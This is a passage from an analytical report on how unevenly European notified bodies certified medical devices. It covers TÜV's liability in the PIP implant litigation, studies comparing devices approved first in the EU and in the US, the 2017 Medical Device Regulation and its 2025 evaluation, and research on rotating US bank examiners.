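French courts disagreed over whether TÜV was liable. The commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, in a case brought by six distributors and 1,700 women. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, and hundreds of women faced repaying their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). France's highest court overturned that ruling and sent the case to Paris.

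In February 2021, in a separate group of claims, the Aix court found against TÜV after all. Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) reports that 13,456 women received €3,000 each as a first payment for anxiety. The court rejected the claims of another 6,205 whose documents did not prove they had the certified model.

Later that year the Paris court also held TÜV liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The Aix court had held it liable from April 2001, so a woman who received her implants in 2005 could win in Aix and lose in Paris. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV was at fault but rejected the Aix court's dates, since the fraud had not begun in 2001 and the missing purchases dated from 2004. It sent the question of dates to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret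 and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more rulings, from January and June 2024, holding that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections.

In February 2023 an appeal court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, most of them British, though TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal.

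French and German judges disagreed mainly about whether anything should have made TÜV suspicious, and less about the law. A German appeal court had considered regular announced visits sufficient because there was no sign of improper production. The German courts accepted as fact that TÜV had never inspected business records, whereas the French judges started from the auditors' own statements that they had checked purchasing.

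### What uneven liability does to a certifier's incentives

The first payments in the Aix case alone come to about €40 million. Suppose an unannounced visit costs €4,000 (an invented figure). A certifier that fears a €40 million bill should pay for the visit if the visit has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing such a fraud. If the courts dismiss every claim, liability gives the certifier no reason to pay for the visit, and its only remaining incentives are its reputation and pressure from its supervisors.

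A certifier cannot pick its courts by choosing where to be based. TÜV is German and its 1997 contract with PIP was under German law, yet French courts held it liable, including to women from other countries. A certifier can, however, turn away French manufacturers or charge them more. Patients have a reason to sue in France if they can. The British claimants in the 2024 case are the clearest example in the affair of people suing in the more favourable forum.

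The Court of Justice's ruling also has the awkward side effect that certifiers who read fewer records are less likely to acquire a duty to investigate, because that duty begins when there is evidence of a problem. The French judges partly limited this effect by treating the purchasing records as evidence even though the auditors had noticed nothing wrong. A cautious certifier might respond by checking purchasing records properly or by not requesting them.

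In *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the law firm CMS warns certifiers that they cannot use a maker's fraud as a defence and that distributors may claim as well as patients. Certifiers also face legal action for being too strict, as the Norwegian body did for suspending a heart stent. CMS notes that makers in some other countries may have only contract or tort claims, which are harder to bring. A certifier will lean towards leniency where makers can challenge it easily and patients cannot, and towards caution where the reverse is true.

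### Did PIP choose TÜV because it was lenient?

PIP could choose its certifier, like any other maker, so forum shopping was possible. None of the judgments records why it chose TÜV, but there are ordinary explanations, such as TÜV's well-known name and its French sister company, which could supply the auditors. PIP also chose TÜV five years before the fraud began, by the criminal investigation's dating.

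PIP may still have had a bad reason to stay. By 2002 it knew that TÜV announced its visits, and it kept the same certifier through three renewals and a new design review. A firm that shops for leniency by staying where it is leaves no evidence behind, because all it does is renew a contract. But it is doubtful that a change would have exposed PIP to a much stricter regime. Notified bodies did not all use their inspection powers alike, but there was no established practice of unannounced visits until the reforms that followed PIP. (The certifiers' trade association complains in TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* that a newer Commission proposal would largely abolish them.)

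PIP's managers would have been dishonest under any certifier, but weak inspection let their fraud last. If the auditors had followed up the missing purchases in November 2004, it would have ended more than five years earlier. The same European rule made surprise visits optional everywhere, so the weakness did not depend on a difference between countries. If every certifier had behaved as TÜV did, enforcement would have been uniform and PIP would still have gone on selling.

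Unequal enforcement may have delayed the discovery by keeping warnings from crossing borders, but there is little evidence for this. Its effect on compensation is much clearer, because what a woman received depended on where she had her operation and where she sued.

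## Devices approved first in Europe compared with devices approved first in the United States

In 2000 American authorities refused to let PIP sell its breast implants in the United States, but women in Europe kept receiving them until 2010. Researchers have compared several hundred devices to find out whether Europeans generally faced more danger from new devices, since one company's history can't show that.

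A European notified body certified that a device was safe and performed as its maker intended. For the riskiest devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also required evidence of effectiveness from clinical trials. For some products, such as heart stents, these had to be large randomised trials. Companies could therefore enter Europe first and apply in the United States later or not at all.

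Getting a device approved first in Europe differs from hiring a lenient certifier because the United States does not accept the CE marking. American patients were still protected by their own country's rules, while Europeans used the devices during the years when least was known about them.

### Alerts and recalls for 309 devices

Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, searched press releases and approval announcements for new cardiovascular, bone and nerve devices that received the CE marking between 2005 and 2010. They found 309 devices, 245 of them cardiovascular, and searched regulators' databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

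The United States also approved 206 of the 309 devices approved in Europe. Of these 206, 129 were approved first in Europe and 77 first in the United States. The Europe-first group also included the 103 devices approved only in Europe, for a total of 232. Alerts or recalls affected 62 of those 232 devices (27%) and 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%).

Older devices have had more time to fail, so the researchers also calculated a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly problems arise in two groups. After adjusting for device type, regulatory pathway, company size and period, they found that problems arose 2.9 times as fast in Europe-first devices. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, partly because so few America-first devices had problems. Four more such devices would have raised their share from 14% to 19%. For recalls alone the ratio was 4.6, according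 to Cardiac Rhythm News' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

A device approved first could be ahead by weeks or by years. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the median gap between the two approvals as 36.3 months for devices that went through the FDA's full review, known as premarket approval, and one month for devices on the quicker 510(k) route, where the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. About 40% of the 206 devices took the quicker route. OrthoBuzz (2016), a blog for orthopaedic surgeons, reported that the FDA had been faster than Europe with orthopaedic devices. A lead of a few weeks can hardly have changed how safe a device was, so any effect of weaker testing should come mainly from the riskier devices with the long gaps.

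Doctors often could not check the evidence themselves. Of the 75 devices that the researchers classed as major innovations, 37 (49%) had a published pivotal trial, the main test of whether a device works. Only 7% had one by a year after approval.

### The industry's count of recalls

Five years earlier, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had found no difference between the two systems. Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall (2011), in *EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment*, started from 1,412 warnings that European authorities had sent one another between 2005 and 2009. They collected public notices equivalent to about 60% of these, dropped diagnostic and radiology products, and graded the rest on the FDA's severity scale, which gave 63 recalls of the most serious kind. Multiplying by 1.66 to account for the missing notices gave 105, or 21 a year, compared with the 21.2 a year that an American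 study had counted in the United States.

Equal recall counts don't show equal risk, because 21 recalls in a market with twice as many devices represent half the rate. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could count the devices on sale in Europe, because approval was a private matter between maker and notified body. They thought Europe probably approved more devices than the United States, which would make its recall rate slightly lower. Hwang and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating what share of a list of devices went wrong, although their list came from public announcements and covers only three specialties.

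The BCG count also combines devices regardless of their route to market. Of the 63 serious recalls in Europe, 23 matched serious recalls in the United States. A faulty device sold in both places adds one recall to each total, which makes the totals more similar even if one system lets in many more bad devices of its own.

The European figures depend on the assumption that the authorities' warnings captured every serious problem. That is doubtful, because some states sent no warnings at all in 2010, according to the European Commission. Writing for the campaign group Public Citizen, Wolfe and Carome add in *Report critical of U.S. medical device approval process is flawed* that BCG offered no evidence that European and American authorities needed equally strong grounds to act.

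They also object that BCG compared recall dates without accounting for how long each device had been on sale. European recall notices came out about three weeks earlier on average, but BCG's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012) found that devices needing the FDA's full review had reached Europe an average of 43 months before the United States. If both averages held for one faulty device, Europeans would have used it for about three and a half years longer than Americans before it was recalled.

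AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade association, paid for the 2011 study by Davis and colleagues while it was campaigning against slower approvals. Davis and colleagues disclosed their sponsor and acknowledged several weaknesses, but they also judged it likely that overall recall rates were "virtually identical". They counted recalls but not devices, so their data can't establish this. Hwang received funding from Harvard University and one of its health policy programmes, and had worked for the investment firms Blackstone and Bain Capital.

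### Other explanations for the gap

Hwang and colleagues' result could arise without any failure of European oversight if riskier devices tend to go to Europe first. Differences between devices can produce large differences in recall rates even within one country. Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim (2012), in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, reviewed 20 studies and reports, one of which found that 0.85% of devices that passed the FDA's full review later had a serious recall, against 0.16% of those on the quicker route. The rate is higher because the FDA reserves full review for heart valves and similar products, which have more ways to hurt people, not because strict review makes devices dangerous. Hwang and colleagues adjusted for regulatory pathway and medical specialty, which should remove some of this effect, but the adjustments they list do not include how novel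 each device was.

Their sample also leaves out devices that were approved first in the United States and failed before reaching Europe, because every device in it had a CE marking. It does include devices that were approved first in Europe and failed before reaching the United States, which are among the 103 with European approval only. The missing group could be sizeable, because BCG found that 85 of 387 devices that had passed the FDA's full review had never gone on sale in Europe. Leaving it out makes devices approved first in the United States look safer than they were, by an unknown amount.

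BCG's 2012 study has the opposite bias. It reported that only two of the recently approved devices in its sample, which included 62 with known European approval dates, had any recall or safety issue between European and American approval. But the FDA had eventually approved every device in the sample, so the study left out any that failed badly enough in Europe to be abandoned.

The hazard ratio only partly accounts for exposure, because it adjusts for time on the market but not for the number of patients. A fault that affects one patient in 5,000 will probably be found if surgeons implant 50,000 devices but may never be found if they implant 500. The first market also gets the device while surgeons are still learning to use it, and some of their early mistakes will look like faults in the device.

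Reporting habits also differ, and can change quickly. In the United Kingdom, manufacturers' safety notices rose from 62 in 2006 to 757 in 2010, according to one of the studies that Kramer and colleagues reviewed, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. The rise in notices was too large to be explained by more dangerous devices alone. American records also have gaps. The FDA had collected 679 reports about one defibrillator lead without identifying the fault, and the recall came three months after doctors published a series of cases. A more recent study, described in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, found that manufacturers filed 22.4% of reports on high-risk devices late. Still, Europe's records were less complete, which would tend to hide faults in devices sold only there. Better European reporting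 might therefore have widened the gap that Hwang and colleagues found.

A calculation suggests that weaker testing is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Davis and colleagues attributed 46% of serious European recalls to problems that review before sale might catch, such as design errors and poor instructions, and the rest to manufacturing, suppliers and other causes. If perfect review had prevented all the problems it might catch and none of the others, the share of Europe-first devices with problems would have fallen from 27% to about 14%, the same as the America-first share. American review is not perfect, so something else probably contributed. The calculation is rough because Hwang and colleagues also counted milder alerts, and Kramer and colleagues call it "highly subjective" to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have spotted.

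Early entry to the European market is associated with later safety problems, and less thorough testing probably caused part of that association. The studies don't show how large that part was. They also can't be used to compare European certifiers, which the fake hip investigation showed to differ, because no study separates devices by the notified body that approved them.

### What patients gained from early access

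Early approval can also benefit patients. BCG's examples include a telescope implanted in the eye for people with advanced macular degeneration, which reached Europe 18 months before the United States, and a graft for repairing aneurysms in the chest. American surgeons used about 12,000 of the grafts in the three years after US approval, and BCG estimated that a similar number of patients went without one during the 44-month US delay.

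The FDA replied to such arguments in 2012 with its own list of twelve devices that Europe had approved and the United States had not. Four had seriously harmed patients, and the other eight would have failed the FDA's test of effectiveness. BCG answered that twelve devices were under 2% of high-risk approvals in the period. Because BCG chose successes and the FDA chose failures, neither list shows whether earlier approval does more good than harm overall. Hwang and colleagues add that a device's true benefits may become known only after the trials the FDA requires, so patients who receive it earlier can't tell whether it will prove a success or a failure.

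### How much testing is enough for a stent

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, tried to weigh earlier access against weaker evidence for coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold open arteries of the heart. They used monthly prices and quantities from 372 American and 416 European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. European doctors could choose among 39 stents on average and American doctors among 11. Stents that eventually reached both markets came to Europe 10 months earlier. But researchers had published trials before launch for about 86% of the American stents and only 20% of the European ones, and the typical published trial programme covered 1,313 patients in the United States and 280 in Europe.

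Some stents on sale in Europe were also in American trials, and others were not. European doctors were at first similarly uncertain about the quality of both groups. Their use of the stents in trials then became steadier and rose, which suggests that they were learning from the results and valued what they learned. Their use of the other stents showed neither change, so they learned almost nothing from ordinary use.

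From these patterns the two economists estimated how much doctors disliked uncertainty and how quickly trials reduced it. In their model, the remaining uncertainty about a new stent's quality after *T* months of American-style trials, on top of the European requirements, is approximately

1 ÷ √(10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6*T*).

The 10.4 stands for what doctors know about stents in general, and the 18.8 for what European testing adds. European testing therefore gave almost as much information as 12 months of American trials. Without extra trials, the uncertainty is about 0.19. Twelve extra months reduce it to 0.14, and another twelve only to 0.12. Each month of delay keeps the stent from patients and costs the maker about $1.6 million, so at some point more testing does more harm than good.

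Grennan and Town found that the best testing requirement for stents was 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's. Adopting it would have raised the total benefit to European patients and stent makers by about 4% to 6%. The FDA's requirements were close to this optimum.

European doctors could read the results of American trials for free, and if the United States had cut its testing to the European level, the benefit from stents in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%. Allowing for this information, the gain from stricter European rules shrinks by more than half, and under one set of assumptions it is indistinguishable from zero. A lenient jurisdiction can thus do fairly well while a strict one requires the trials, but both would lose that evidence if neither did.

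Hwang told TCTMD that European clinicians were sensibly waiting for American results, and that devices without trials "essentially aren't used". Grennan and Town, however, found that in an average month, 49% of the stents European hospitals used were not yet available in the United States, and 23% never would be.

The estimate does not transfer easily to other devices. If doctors had been half as unsure about the quality of new stents, almost no extra testing would have been worthwhile, and if they had been twice as unsure, the gain from it would have roughly doubled. If trials had been five times as expensive, the best trial length would have fallen to seven months or less in the version of the model where high costs keep some makers out. The study also measures effectiveness more than safety. Europe and the United States both checked stents for basic safety, so the data contain no market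 without such checks, and Grennan and Town saw no sign that unsafe stents had reached Europe. The estimate therefore does not cover safety failures such as hip implants that shed metal into the blood.

In their model, a third policy does better than both existing ones. If doctors could learn as much from patients treated after approval as from trials, at no extra cost, regulators could approve stents early and the total benefit would rise by up to 18%. Hospitals would have to record which device each patient received and what happened afterwards. However, *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on European registries of heart and joint implants, notes that researchers produce clinical outcome data for only a small minority of devices, even among high-risk ones.

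No later study appears to have repeated Hwang and colleagues' comparison, this time counting the patients treated. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* still relies on their result. It also quotes an email in which a notified body said that it worked on behalf of the manufacturer and regarded the clinical data as "commercially sensitive".

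## How Europe tried to make its device certifiers equally strict, 2013 to 2026

The PIP scandal and the fake hip convinced European governments that their notified bodies differed too much in strictness. A maker that wanted an easy approval could go straight to a lax certifier or apply to several in turn until one accepted, and a certifier could rely on a lenient authority in its home country. Each later reform made at least one of these harder, but none created a single European supervisor for certifiers.

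### Outside inspectors, 2012 to 2014

In February 2012 the European Commission and the member states agreed on emergency measures that needed no new legislation. Each state would re-examine the bodies it had authorised to certify high-risk devices. By the end of the year nearly all had done so and confirmed the authorisations, according to the Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). At least eight countries had ordered corrections or narrowed what a body could certify, and one body had asked to give up its authorisation.

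A state that checks only its own certifiers cannot tell whether it is laxer than its neighbours. In February 2013 the Commission therefore started joint assessments, in which its inspectors and experts from other states examine a notified body together with the national authority. Participation was voluntary at first. By May 2014 teams had examined at least one body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any, and they found between 5 and 20 breaches at each one. In about half of the countries some breaches were major. The most common faults were missing evidence of staff qualifications, shallow review of manufacturers' clinical evidence and poor sampling of technical files. Many of these bodies had presumably just passed a check by their own government, so the joint teams were finding faults that the national authorities had missed or tolerated.

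In September 2013 the Commission adopted an implementing regulation that barred states from authorising a notified body, or renewing its authorisation, without a joint assessment. The other states could read the assessment report. These rules made it harder for certifiers to rely on a lenient home authority. One of the first five compulsory assessments ended with the rejection of a new applicant.

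Nobody seems to have published a full count of the bodies that lost or gave up their authorisation in this period. The European Commission mentions one that lost its authorisation completely after a joint visit, the one that gave it up in 2012, and "several" that stopped work during 2013 before anyone had announced a visit. Those that left early may have expected to fail, or may have been too small for the extra work to be worthwhile.

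The teams visited only one certifier in most countries, while Germany alone had 16 in 2012. A manufacturer looking for a lax certifier could still use any that the teams had missed.

In a recommendation of the same month, the Commission advised notified bodies to make unannounced factory visits and, where a manufacturer might switch materials, to compare the quantity of material bought with the number of finished products. Either check could have exposed PIP. The recommendation was not binding, and practice changed slowly. Of the 22 bodies that joint teams assessed in the year to February 2014, only five had ever made an unannounced visit. Another 14 had the right to do so under their contracts, terms or certificates but had not used it. By April 2014, 41 of the 42 bodies at a meeting reported that their authorities had asked them to take account of the recommendation.

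Controls on devices already on sale stayed uneven. Authorities sent one another 1,029 warnings in 2013, nearly 50% more than in 2011, but two states sent 60% of them. Germany and the United Kingdom had sent about the same share in 2010. Five countries never joined the monthly calls the Commission set up to discuss suspect devices.

### The 2017 Regulation and the routes it closed

The lasting reform was the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021. Each member state had to write the earlier directives into its own law, but the Regulation applies directly in every state. It also cancelled every certifier's existing authorisation, so none could keep one obtained from a lenient authority.

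To get a new authorisation (a "designation"), a certifier applies to its national authority. A joint team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other states, then reviews the certifier's documents and visits its offices. The certifier draws up a plan to correct any problems the team finds, the team gives its opinion on the plan, and the national authority decides whether to grant the designation.

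By October 2025, 51 bodies had a designation for medical devices and 12 applications were pending, according to the European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025). Six of the 51 were newcomers, and the other 45 had also worked under the directives. Europe had 78 notified bodies in August 2011, so at least 33 of those, or 42%, had not made the transition. This is a larger reduction than the joint audits achieved, but the bodies that dropped out were not necessarily weak certifiers. British bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU, others may have merged or still be waiting, and some good small ones may have found the cost too high.

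The Regulation also sets detailed requirements for certifiers. Staff who review product files need four years' experience in the field, including two with the technology in question. A notified body may not advise the makers whose devices it assesses, and its assessors' pay may not depend on the results. It must visit each maker unannounced at least once every five years. These rules raise the minimum standard for even the laxest body. But the old rules already forbade some of the same conduct, such as the advice a Slovak body offered the BMJ's reporters, so the improvement depends on whether anyone checks compliance.

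Article 53 of the Regulation targets makers that apply repeatedly. A maker may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. When it applies to one, it must declare any application it withdrew from another before a decision, and give details of any that another body refused. In the illustration with fourteen strict certifiers, such disclosure sharply cut a dangerous device's chances of certification. Declaring withdrawals matters as much as declaring refusals, because a maker that expects a refusal could otherwise withdraw and apply elsewhere without disclosing it.

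This protection has three gaps. A maker willing to hide a defect may also hide a refusal. A certifier can catch the lie only if it can look the maker up. The duty to disclose refusals begins only when a maker applies, so makers can still compare certifiers' quotes and sales pitches first, as the BMJ's reporters did.

The last gap is that most refusals carry little information about safety. Of the 1,149 refused applications that the European Commission reports on, 631 were for devices the certifier had no authority to assess, 179 were incomplete and 148 put the product in the wrong category. The remaining 191, or 17%, might have involved a fault in the device. A certifier that sees a recorded refusal has to find out the reason for it.

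For new implants in the highest risk class, and some devices that deliver medicines, a certifier must send its review of the clinical evidence to an independent expert panel, which may give an opinion before the certifier issues a certificate. The certifier may disagree with the opinion but must justify doing so. The same panels serve all of Europe, so a maker cannot avoid them by changing certifier. A new metal hip like the Changi would have had to go through this procedure.

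The panels receive few files, however. Notified bodies sent them 77 in 2024, including some for diagnostic tests, and by then the panels had issued 31 opinions in total. Notified bodies had issued about 10,500 certificates for devices under the Regulation by October 2024. Most of those were for products the procedure was never meant to cover, but the panels can hardly have done much to make certifiers' everyday work more consistent.

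EUDAMED, a shared European database, could do more because it lists devices, makers and certificates, including those that notified bodies have refused or withdrawn. A certifier could use it to check a maker's declaration, and researchers could compare the devices that different certifiers approved. In 2017 the Commission expected to have it fully running between 2022 and 2024. It later set 28 May 2026 as the date for compulsory use of four of the six parts, including the one for certificates. The part that records incidents was to follow, and without it nobody can use the database to tell whether one certifier's devices fail more often than another's.

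### How far apart certifiers were to begin with

Dobrzynska's team provides some of the only figures on how often individual notified bodies say no. Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification*, asked 40 bodies about high-risk implants and other devices in the top class between August 2012 and May 2021. The survey was part of CORE-MD, an EU-funded research project on clinical evidence for devices. Thirteen bodies replied, and eleven of them gave figures, which add up to about 2,600 certificates and 327 refusals. The five with the most certificates differed widely:

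| Certificates issued | Applications refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| 563 | 0 | 0% |
| 441 | 75 | 15% |
| 305 | 35 | 10% |
| 118 | 5 | 4% |

Luck cannot explain the body with no refusals. If it had refused applications at a rate of even 1%, the chance of 563 approvals in a row would have been 0.99^563, or about 0.3%. It may still have been as strict as the others if it sent weak files back to be mended instead of refusing them. (The figures for the largest body are estimates.)

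The bodies also differed in how they handled uncertain evidence. Only three of the 13 had ever attached conditions to a certificate, such as a narrower use or a compulsory follow-up study. One of the three described approving three new devices on condition that the maker study them further. It later cancelled one certificate, lifted the conditions on another and continued the study of the third. A maker with a promising but poorly tested device might therefore have got a conditional certificate from one body and a refusal from another.

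The bodies that replied may not be typical, since 27 others did not take part and the few that gave a reason mostly cited overwork. All the decisions were made under the old directives, so the survey shows how things stood before the Regulation took effect. Dobrzynska and colleagues recommend repeating it once the new rules are fully in force.

### What the Commission found in 2025

In its December 2025 evaluation, the European Commission concluded that the designation and oversight of notified bodies "remain uneven". It rated both negative on a five-step scale and gave its lowest score to the consistency and predictability of assessments.

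Designation took 1,041 days on average, or almost three years, though the most recent successful applicant needed 745. The two slowest steps, with medians of 245 and 197 days, were when the national authority checks on site that the certifier has made its corrections and when it prepares its decision after hearing from the joint team. Both take place between the certifier and its own authority, so the delay comes mainly from the national part of the procedure. The number of faults assessors recorded also varied a good deal between states, perhaps because some authorities look harder or some applicants were worse prepared.

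The reform brought outsiders into the designation of certifiers but left day-to-day supervision to national authorities, as under the directives. Each authority audits its own certifiers, reads a selection of their files and publishes a summary, and no European body oversees the work directly. Authorities meet to exchange views (a working group on oversight had met 21 times), but they follow different procedures and reach different results. If a certifier becomes less strict after satisfying a joint team, only its home authority will be checking it until its next full reassessment.

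Makers saw no improvement. In the public consultation, respondents were more likely to call certifiers' assessments inconsistent under the Regulation than under the directives. Only 24 of 240 agreed that the Regulation had created a level playing field for companies. All certifiers now publish their fees, as the law requires, but most do not use the common template, so makers still find it hard to compare prices.

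The evaluation also records that no major safety crisis has occurred since the Regulation took effect. Some checks after sale have clearly increased, with authorities testing more than eight times as many product samples as before and makers' reports of serious incidents rising by over 20% between 2022 and 2024.

### Why complaints and quiet years prove little

The Commission had not measured uniformity before the reform, so it asked people whether things had improved. It warns that those with a grievance were more likely to answer. Even a perfect sample of makers would be a poor measure of uniformity, because makers see how long certification takes, what it costs and how they are questioned, but not whether two certifiers would reject the same dangerous implant. If a lax certifier became strict, its clients would find it unpredictable, even though certifiers had become more alike. Makers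 were also dealing with new rules, new staff and a pandemic, any of which could have worsened their opinion.

In a study for the Commission, 71% of consultants and notified bodies thought trust in the system had grown, but only 46% of companies and trade associations did. Self-interest might have shaped both answers, since consultants and notified bodies earn their living from the new rules and companies pay for them.

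The absence of scandal has a different weakness as evidence. Most devices on the market still have certificates from the old directives, so it mostly reflects devices that the Regulation has not yet touched. Scandals can also take years to surface. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years before inspectors found it, whereas the Regulation had applied for only about four and a half years when the Commission wrote its evaluation.

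Four and a half years without a major scandal is weak evidence that the reform worked, even if scandals surface immediately. If major scandals come to light independently of one another, once every five years on average, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^−0.9, or about 41%, even without any reform.

A 20% rise in incident reports could come from worse devices or from better reporting, and the European Commission says it cannot tell which.

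In *Deficiencies of the EU Medical Device Regulation when applying its own rules*, Haimerl, D'Agosto and colleagues (2026) treated the Regulation as if it were a medical device and concluded that it would fail its own tests, which require a maker to set measurable goals and show that the product meets them. The comparison is partly rhetorical, because a law can't be tried on a few hundred patients before it takes effect. But regulators could have sent the same test file to every notified body before and after the reform and compared the decisions. The BMJ's reporters began to do roughly this in 2012, and no authority appears to have repeated it.

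### Queues, extended deadlines and withdrawn products

The new rules made notified bodies scarce just when every maker needed one. All devices with old certificates had to be assessed again while the notified bodies were still waiting for designation. By October 2024 makers had filed about 28,000 applications and notified bodies had issued 10,554 certificates. That is 42% of the 25,034 total under the directives, though the European Commission calls the two numbers comparable. A certificate for both the maker's quality system and its product usually took 13 to 24 months.

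Lawmakers responded by postponing the deadlines. They delayed the start of the Regulation by a year because of the pandemic, and in 2023 they extended the validity of old certificates, on certain conditions, to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones. This kept products available, but it also means a device certified by a lax body under the directives may stay on sale more than ten years after the reform meant to deal with such bodies.

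Certification also costs more. A maker of a high-risk implant normally needs one certificate for its quality system and another for the product. Average fees for the most recent certificates were about €49,000 and €63,000. The total of €112,000 is more than twice the highest quote the BMJ's reporters received in 2012. The comparison is rough because many of these makers were larger than the reporters' fictitious company, but it suggests that assessors now spend more time on each file. Higher fees most affect small firms and products with few buyers.

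The number of products that have disappeared is uncertain. In a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, 52% of makers intended to move all their devices for rare conditions to the new rules and 29% intended to move none. In another industry survey, 58% of makers that were dropping a product in the EU planned to keep selling it elsewhere. These makers have an interest in lighter rules, and some withdrawn devices were old or unprofitable anyway. The Commission could not estimate what share of the losses the Regulation caused. But 61% of hospital pharmacists in a European survey also reported shortages. Since January 2025, makers have officially warned of about 40 supply interruptions that could endanger patients, roughly a third of them for devices with no alternative.

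Scarcity can also give device makers a new reason to shop around. At 14 of 50 notified bodies, fewer than a quarter of clients had finished certifying their devices under the new rules, while at another 14 more than three-quarters had. Differences in how well clients prepare may explain some of this gap, but a maker facing a deadline still has good reason to prefer the faster group.

When a device is needed urgently, a national authority can also allow it onto its own market without a completed assessment. States have done this 750 times under the Regulation, often with several states permitting the same device. Unlike a CE marking, these permits do not give access to the whole European market, so a lenient state mainly puts its own patients at risk.

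### The reform proposed in December 2025

The Commission published its evaluation together with a proposal to simplify the Regulation. For certifiers, the main changes are an end to compulsory recertification every five years and more predictable timelines for their decisions, according to Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Some devices would also move to a lower risk class, and new ones that count as breakthroughs would get a route of their own. (The proposal also changes how the AI Act applies to devices that contain AI.)

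Predictable timelines would remove an innocent reason for changing certifier, since a maker would gain little by finding a quicker one. They could also push a slow, careful certifier to decide before it has finished its review. Ending routine recertification would probably have a smaller effect. TÜV Rheinland renewed PIP's approval three times without discovering the fraud, which suggests that renewal audits announced in advance do little against a maker determined to cheat.

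Unannounced visits matter more for cases like PIP. The TÜV-Verband, which represents inspection companies and so has an interest in more inspections, fears that the proposal would largely abolish these visits. If it does, certifiers that still choose to make them will compete with certifiers that don't, much as they did before 2013.

The proposal instead bases oversight on risk, with fewer checks where there is less reason for concern. Notified bodies need to know about incidents to judge risk, and RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that a trade group has asked for them to have access to EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database. In 2014, data protection rules kept them from seeing the incident reports in EUDAMED's predecessor.

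The European Parliament's public health committee has approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its own position. The TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of that position but warned that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. It suggested cutting inspections and fees only for makers with a proven record of quality. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on one text before it becomes law.

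## Two better-controlled tests: US bank supervisors and pollution auditors in Gujarat

The medical device data rarely show whether a difference in failures comes from laxer checkers or from riskier devices. Two studies from other fields avoid this problem. In American banking, a law made state and federal supervisors take turns supervising the same banks. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly assigned polluting factories to two ways of hiring an auditor.

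### Two examiners at the same bank

A commercial bank in the United States can operate under a national or a state charter, which is its licence to do business. A federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. State banking departments supervise state banks together with a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

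All these agencies rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on the same scale, called CAMELS after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They examine banks rated 3 or worse more often and are more likely to order them to change how they operate. Ratings also affect what a bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may merge.

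Because banks choose their charter, a simple comparison of ratings would mix the strictness of supervisors with the quality of the banks that chose them. Under the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal examiners began to alternate at state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller ones. Since the schedule decided whose turn it was, regardless of the bank's health, if federal examiners gave the same banks systematically worse ratings, the difference had to come from the examiners.

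In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues analysed these alternating examinations from 1996 to 2010. State-chartered banks made up about 80% of US commercial banks in that period but held 38% of the assets. Only banks rated 1 or 2 at their last examination took part in the rotation, so the results mostly describe small banks that looked healthy.

A change from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of a standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. Federal examiners issued 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State examiners issued 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened at a federal visit and partly recovered at the next state visit. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

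After federal examinations, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits, while their lending grew at the same pace. Federal examiners most likely made the banks acknowledge bad loans that already existed. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal examiner was due, a milder version of what PIP did before its announced audits. This would make federal and state ratings look more alike, so the real difference in strictness may be larger than the measured one.

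State regulators disputed the results. A press article reposted as *Sumit Agarwal* reports their complaint that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, one of the agencies the study found to be strict. One critic, Haraf, added that the researchers should have consulted the state regulators, though the 2013 draft acknowledges feedback from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors. The Federal Reserve's share of downgrades at the banks it supervised fell from 76% in the article to 73% in the draft, and the FDIC's share from 65% to 60%, so the gap between federal and state regulators narrowed but did not disappear.

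### Whether the leniency did harm

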